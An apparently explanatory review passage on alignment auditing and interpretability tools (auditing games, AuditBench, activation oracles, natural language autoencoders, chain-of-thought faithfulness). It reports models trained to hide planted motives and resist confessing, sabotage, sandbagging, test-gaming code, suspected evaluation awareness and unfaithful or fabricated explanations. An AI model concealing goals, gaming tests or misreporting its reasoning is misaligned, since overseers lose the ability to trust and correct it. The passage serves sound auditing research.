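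Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the Llama model with an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies also responded to the documents about the Oxford study and wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimals or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers knew the answer before they looked, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

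### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with an agent, a language model that works through a task using tools. It solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. Within a single run, the agent tended to stick with its early ideas, and combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were crucial to its success. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

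*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it.

All 56 models then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that, before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stricter training, which penalised confessions directly, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

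An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Three of the tools prompted the model in unusual ways. With text completion, the model continued raw text without the chat format. With user sampling, it wrote the user's message, and with prefilling, it continued a reply whose first words were supplied. In the assisted versions, another language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

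| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easier models. For document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

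An SAE sometimes helped the agent a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this by chatting in only 1 of 16 runs. When given SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. With assisted prefilling, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE produced features for the format of programming problems, but agents responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", because a tool can produce relevant evidence without leading the investigator to the right hypothesis.

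How well a model conceals its behavior matters as much in other auditing games. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without accusing two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the investigators could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose. A participant in the discussion of *auditing games for sandbagging paper* mentions SAE features for errors, hedging and refusal that were more active in the underperforming models, but the search was quick and its results were perhaps too open to personal interpretation.

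### Reading the model or finding the documents

A tool can also help investigators win an auditing game by leading them to the training data. Bricken and colleagues' agents could solve the Marks game with an SAE trained on text that included the invented Oxford documents, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. If many documents discuss reward-model bias, an SAE trained on them will probably form a feature for it. An auditor can learn what to look for from that feature even if it has no influence on whether the model puts chocolate in a recipe.

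Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. An SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help their agents. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Ordinary search worked well. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected the problem to have started there.

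The feature in the Llama replication is some evidence that an SAE can reveal more than its own training text. Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause without access to the training data, which is also some evidence of this.

A company that audits its own model may only need to find the documents, since they show where the behaviour came from and the company can remove them and retrain. But if a motive arose by accident, probably no document would describe it. The documents also don't show whether the model uses one representation of reward models in all its odd behaviours. To test that, researchers could suppress the suspected representation while the model answers questions about recipes, films and populations. The behaviours should weaken together if one motive drives them, but if they are separate habits, suppressing a feature for one should leave the others intact.

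### Planted and unplanned motives

A motive similar to the one planted in the Marks game also arises unplanned. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also defend the planted motive as realistic, because exploiting reward models contributes to flattery in real chatbots.

The training is less realistic, because each document-trained model in AuditBench learned from 40,000 generated documents about a single behaviour. Minder and others found that such narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations even when it reads unrelated text, so a simple comparison with the original model can reveal the topic. Tools that do well on these models might be detecting traces of the artificial training method.

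Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects interpretability tools' scores on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some behaviour so that researchers can study it. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusted so that all seven produced it about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often did not do so for another.

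The most realistic method changed some of the data in the model's original post-training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end, and it usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them from another model's replies. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in those trained directly. Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect on how hard quirks were to find.

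Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that it often damages a model's other abilities. One published set of models contains a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car, but at least one of them gives only a yes or no and no reasons when someone asks it to explain. Across 19 models from Szablewski's collection, the logit lens, which translates an activation directly into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

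W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the trained one and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q preserves more of the original abilities but weakens the planted behaviour.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd replies from ordinary models instead of planted behaviours, and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the team renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The team then asked another language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with SAEs, activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone, although similar tools had helped with planted behaviours.

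Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to detect because they often show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, "reward model" in the activations behind an omelette recipe is an obvious clue for an auditor. In the randomNum case, the parameter names are already in the prompt, and the hard part is recognising that they caused the mistake. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

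This result does not show that the tools would miss a hidden motive that arose by accident, because misreading a parameter name involves no motive and a real reward-seeker might represent its grader even while writing a recipe. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. They still consider the failure a bad sign for questions that editing a prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but did not say so.

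## Written descriptions of neurons, features and activations

Some interpretability tools write their explanations in English. Such a tool might describe a model's internal state as suspicion that a conversation is a test. This description is a narrative account, but it comes from the model's activations and so has the authority of a measurement. How much trust it deserves depends on how researchers score the descriptions. The first tools of this kind aimed only to label single neurons.

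### Labels for neurons

In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token in new passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

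A label with a high score may still be wrong about what the neuron does. Bills and others acknowledged that their test cannot distinguish a label for the neuron's function from a label for something that usually occurs alongside it.

Huang and others (2023) put the same labels through two stricter tests. In the first, a neuron had to be active on all the text that fitted its label and on no other text. The second was an interchange intervention. If a neuron's label is "plural nouns", for example, copying its activation from a sentence about dogs into one about a dog should push the model from "runs" towards "run". Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on the first test, and in the second the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect. A failed swap does not prove a label wrong, because many other neurons may carry the same information. It does mean that a label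 may accurately describe when a neuron is active but give no information about what the model uses the neuron for.

### The car-and-cat neuron

The poor results for neuron labels fitted most researchers' existing belief that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts, provided that they rarely interfere. Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

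In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the car-and-cat neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature that researchers had described wrongly. This explanation is easy to test, because a plain V shape should activate the neuron and a car without that shape should not.

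Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

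Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%, which depended on how well a label predicted a neuron's activations. Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

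Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote descriptions, which then had to pass three tests:

- A language model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and it distinguished such passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
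- When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.
- Text written to match a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because the predicted activations replaced the neuron's real ones inside the model. Random text makes the first test fairly easy, and simple word counts also did well at a similar task in AxBench. The good results for simulation apply to a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that weak activations matter little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

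In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even with a perfect label for each neuron, someone explaining one word of a large model's output would have to combine more labels than for a small model.

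Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton was estimating how much of a model's computation people understand, while Cammarata was estimating how many of its parts have a recognisable job. Cammarata said that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods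 work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, the running total that all components share, but not into MLP neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, being able to read the neurons would not be enough to read the residual stream. The tools in the rest of this section describe activations from the residual stream.

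### Activation oracles

To use an activation oracle, researchers insert another model's activation into the oracle's input where a word would normally go, then add a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

To train an activation oracle, researchers need activations and questions about them whose answers they already know. Pan and others obtained these by inserting an instruction into a conversation, for example to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Given an activation from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, the oracle was trained to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and others (2025), who coined the term "activation oracle", found that oracles answered questions better if they were first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that came before an activation.

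This kind of training covers only properties that researchers know how to plant, so the oracle has to generalise to anything else, including a motive nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also made confident false statements. For example, one invented a theory about memorable brand names when asked about a reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks.

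The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may say yes because the question makes that answer plausible. A tool that mentions Russian without being asked about it provides better evidence.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question about it. Like an SAE, it learns to reproduce the activation from a more restricted code, but its code is a few short passages of English instead of a small number of active features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

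An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation inserted in place of a word, and generates the description. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a simple learned formula converts its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

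Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce its errors. It adjusts the verbalizer through reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a better estimate.

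The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. Its FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the translation into English and back lost 20–40% of the variation.

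Unaltered copies of a model cannot do this task because they have never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point.

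The formula for L does not measure whether a description is true or readable. A meaningless string of characters would score perfectly if the reconstructor had learned which activation it stood for. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions readable, but the warm start consists of Claude's guesses about another model's internal processing, which it made from the text alone, without seeing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

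### Hidden codes and invented details

Readable text can contain a hidden code, for example in the order of its sentences or its choice of synonyms. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

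Condensing each description to two or three sentences also reduced the FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make the description more coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not consider these drops a sign of a hidden code, because both edits remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the second result suggests that some false statements help the reconstructor.

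They also tested whether descriptions contained information that the activation was likely to hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training on all five tests for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one test. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but scored highest on four of the five tests. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result is a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of how informative a description is.

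SAE features also generally supported the descriptions. Because the features tend to represent broad concepts while the descriptions make narrower claims, their agreement is better evidence for a description's general theme than for its details.

The details in these descriptions are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against that text. For a passage about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description got the topic right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. In general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

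Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

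Anyone with the original text can do this kind of check, but the same method can't show whether a model was planning to deceive its user.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that this problem follows from how an NLA is scored. Suppose a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half helps the reconstructor find the right activation, but the second half, a claim about what the state does, might not help at all. If it doesn't, the score would stay the same after removing it or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

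In practice, almost any change of wording moves the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score still rewards a phrase for moving the reconstruction closer to the original, not for being true. In the deletion experiment, false claims helped more when they were related to the text. Šekrst and Geld would expect this result if the reconstruction only has to be close to the original, whereas if the score measured truth, related and unrelated false claims should be equally useless.

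However, the same experiment partly supports the NLA. True claims about the text helped most, so truth and closeness go together to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether this also holds for claims about what a state does. Researchers could test this in a model with a planted mechanism by deleting true and false claims about the mechanism and comparing the effects.

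### Steering with an edited description

The best reply to the objection comes from experiments that test descriptions against the model's own behaviour. In the rhyming experiment from an earlier section, steering with an edited description changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. Replacing the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An NLA for the wrong layer may therefore describe a plan correctly but be of little use for changing it.

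"Mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. The NLA's descriptions referred to a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, just after the formula, and steered the model at that token with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

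The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so this result suggests more strongly than the rhyme did that the description had captured something the model was using. The result is still fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief that precedes the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may just be responding to the content of the edit, as in the rhyming experiment. On their reading, the state that influences the choice could be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

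Two further tests could help show whether the steering changes how the model represents the rule or only makes it favour even numbers: asking the model directly which numbers earn a reward, and giving it a differently worded task. Only a changed representation should affect its answers in both. It would be harder to distinguish a belief from a record of the instructions, but someone who only wants to know why the model ignored the user's request may not need to, because in both cases the reward formula influenced the answer and the model's response did not mention it.

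### Suspicion of being tested

Researchers most want to use NLAs when a model's thoughts might differ from its words. One concern is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a safety test and may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could attempt blackmail. Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail or mention a test, but an NLA's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

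Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from the model's replies. They counted the whole transcript as aware if a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

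They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

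Next, they took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that said it was being tested and for a similar prompt that did not, and used this difference to steer the model. Steering towards the idea of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the measure. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

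These percentages do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If the descriptions were independent and 0.6% of them referred to a test, about 26% of transcripts (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the 50 tokens rarely came from the passage that mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

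Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that the experiments show this state is a belief. A state that detected artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. Some of the evidence supports them. The grader counted phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and a model can recognise a format without considering what it implies. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool also counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than suspicion of a test.

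The steering experiment is harder for them to explain. Its direction came from a statement that the model was being tested, not from a change of format, and steering away from that direction made the NLA's descriptions mention tests less often. The state the NLA detects therefore seems to overlap with what the model represents when it is told it is being tested. To distinguish suspicion from format, researchers could compare real requests that look like exam questions with realistic test conversations that contain some other clue that they are tests. A measure of suspicion should be higher for the test conversations.

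Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. When asked, the model could reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie. They expect the verbalizer to be more honest because its training rewards a full account of the activation. By Šekrst and Geld's argument, however, a full account only has to identify the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a simple linear probe might work just as well.

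### Finding a planted motive

In the auditing game, researchers know the model's motive, which is to exploit errors in reward models, because they planted it. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motive in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, auditors succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the reply linked this to known biases of reward models. The NLA helped auditors connect the model's odd behaviours to one cause, but it did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

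At a success rate of 12–15%, most audits still failed, and two features of the experiment make the successes harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. They also built the NLA from the model with the planted motive. The verbalizer therefore started with whatever that model had learned about reward models, and might have supplied the explanation from that knowledge when it received an activation about chocolate.

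An NLA for a later layer of the same model provides some evidence against this. Its verbalizer had the same starting knowledge. Its descriptions often included individual biases but did not include the general idea of reward-model bias. The difference suggests that the descriptions depend on what the activation contains. A more direct check would be to take activations from an ordinary model writing a recipe with chocolate and give them to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions still referred to reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

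### Checking the claims that matter

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them with other methods. They did this in their case studies, for instance by finding the faulty training data behind some unexpected replies in Russian. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation works best where it is least needed. When a model may be hiding a goal, there is often no other record to compare with the description.

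They propose that NLAs should separate claims that identify a state from claims about what that state does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also want every report to include the rate of false claims about the input text. The rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown, and they think people should assume it is at least as high.

Their suggested intervention starts by editing a claim about what a state does. If the edit does not change the reconstruction, the score never supported the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would take few resources, but the model may respond to the edit whether or not the original claim was true, a weakness Šekrst and Geld found in the reward experiment. Removing the original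 state and checking whether the behaviour disappears would be a useful second test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a different design, which first reduces an activation to a few learned concepts and then has the describing model answer questions from those alone. This makes it easier to trace an answer to its source, whereas nobody can tell which part of an activation led an NLA to make a particular claim. However, the design can miss anything outside its set of concepts.

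NLAs also require too much compute to use everywhere. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so a complete analysis is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

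These gaps matter because Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes this literally will treat descriptions that mention no hidden motive as proof that the model has none. An NLA may miss a hidden motive because it was applied to the wrong layer or the wrong tokens.

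## The model's own account compared with its computation

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, without special tools or access to its activations. The reply is another narrative account. *What Would Falsify It* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that this explanation comes from a further computation, which starts with the answer already in the text. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer, though people often accept the explanation because it comes from the same system. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may still omit what mattered or describe steps the model never took.

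### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers add a hint to a question to push the model towards one answer, confirm that the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and others (2023) used this method on chains of thought. In one version, the prompt began with example questions whose right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with arguments about the question. Of 426 explanations of such answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

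Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mention hints that change their answers. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Eftekharizadeh tested explanations that models write after they answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three small open models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations mentioned the expert. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

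*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removes evidence instead of adding a hint. This 2026 paper used an image editor to delete one object, such as a backpack, from thousands of photographs, and compared the answers of eight models that process both images and text. It measured how far each model's answer probabilities moved:

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

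Here pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If two answers go from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a large shift. Chains of thought did not do this reliably, and sometimes omitted an object whose removal caused a large shift. Explanations written after the answer did better, even though they could not have influenced it.

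The paper also used a simpler score, which counts a failure only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanations do not mention the object. Most models scored well, but a high score is easy to get. If removing an object changes 5 answers in 100, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 95%.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's explanation with its behaviour. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku could compare an explanation with the model's computation. They used attribution graphs to study how the model adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer.

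When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. One path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the model did not carry a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

The model's account is plausible because it describes a correct method that most people learned at school. An intervention could test it against the mechanistic account. If researchers changed the rough estimate from 92 to 72 and left the last digit alone, a model that uses the two paths should answer 75. The model's own account doesn't predict this change, because the school method doesn't use a rough estimate.

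### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers caution that their method could have missed one.

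In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The real cosine is about 0.755. According to the graph, the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find the number it needed. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the user's suggestion, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. When they did the same with a problem the model could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, it always reached the right answer. The first result contradicts the model's own account, because the suggestion should not have mattered if the model had calculated the cosine as it claimed.

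Someone could have learned that the answer depended on the suggestion by changing the suggestion, without looking inside the model. The graph also shows how the model used the suggestion, but not why, because the method does not trace what determines attention. The researchers call the model's backwards calculation "motivated reasoning", which is itself a narrative account. Their evidence supports the calculation, but not any particular motive for it, such as a wish to please the user.

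### Checking written reasoning automatically

The researchers chose these problems because they already suspected what they would find. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to automate the comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Tracing every token of a long chain of thought would take too much computing power, so they select a few tokens in each sentence that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. They build a small attribution graph for each sentence and compress it into a list of numbers. They make a second list by averaging the model's activations over the sentence's words. They then compare how the sentences relate to one another in the two sets of lists, and treat a large difference as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

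On four datasets, this detector did better than the other methods Shen and colleagues tried. However, the datasets' labels are based on visible signs of unfaithfulness, not on knowledge of the model's computation. Agreement with those labels therefore doesn't show that the detector would catch a smooth, convincing chain of thought that hides the real cause. Both sets of lists also come from the model's internals, so the detector never directly compares the meaning of a sentence with what a circuit does.

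*Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using questions with an unstated middle step. Asked which country the director of the film *Persona* is from, a model might answer "Sweden" and then explain that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The method decodes the activations involved in producing the answer and checks whether Bergman appears there. The decoding can use SAE features or a model's description of the activation in words, so the method has the weaknesses of those tools. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that it measures whether a model's explanation is consistent with its decoded activations, and cannot capture all of the model's reasoning.

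### Injected concepts

A model that describes its addition wrongly may still be able to report other internal states. To test this, researchers need a state that they know is present. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic creates one through concept injection, a form of steering. Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt to get a direction for capitals. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. When he added the direction to its activations, the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

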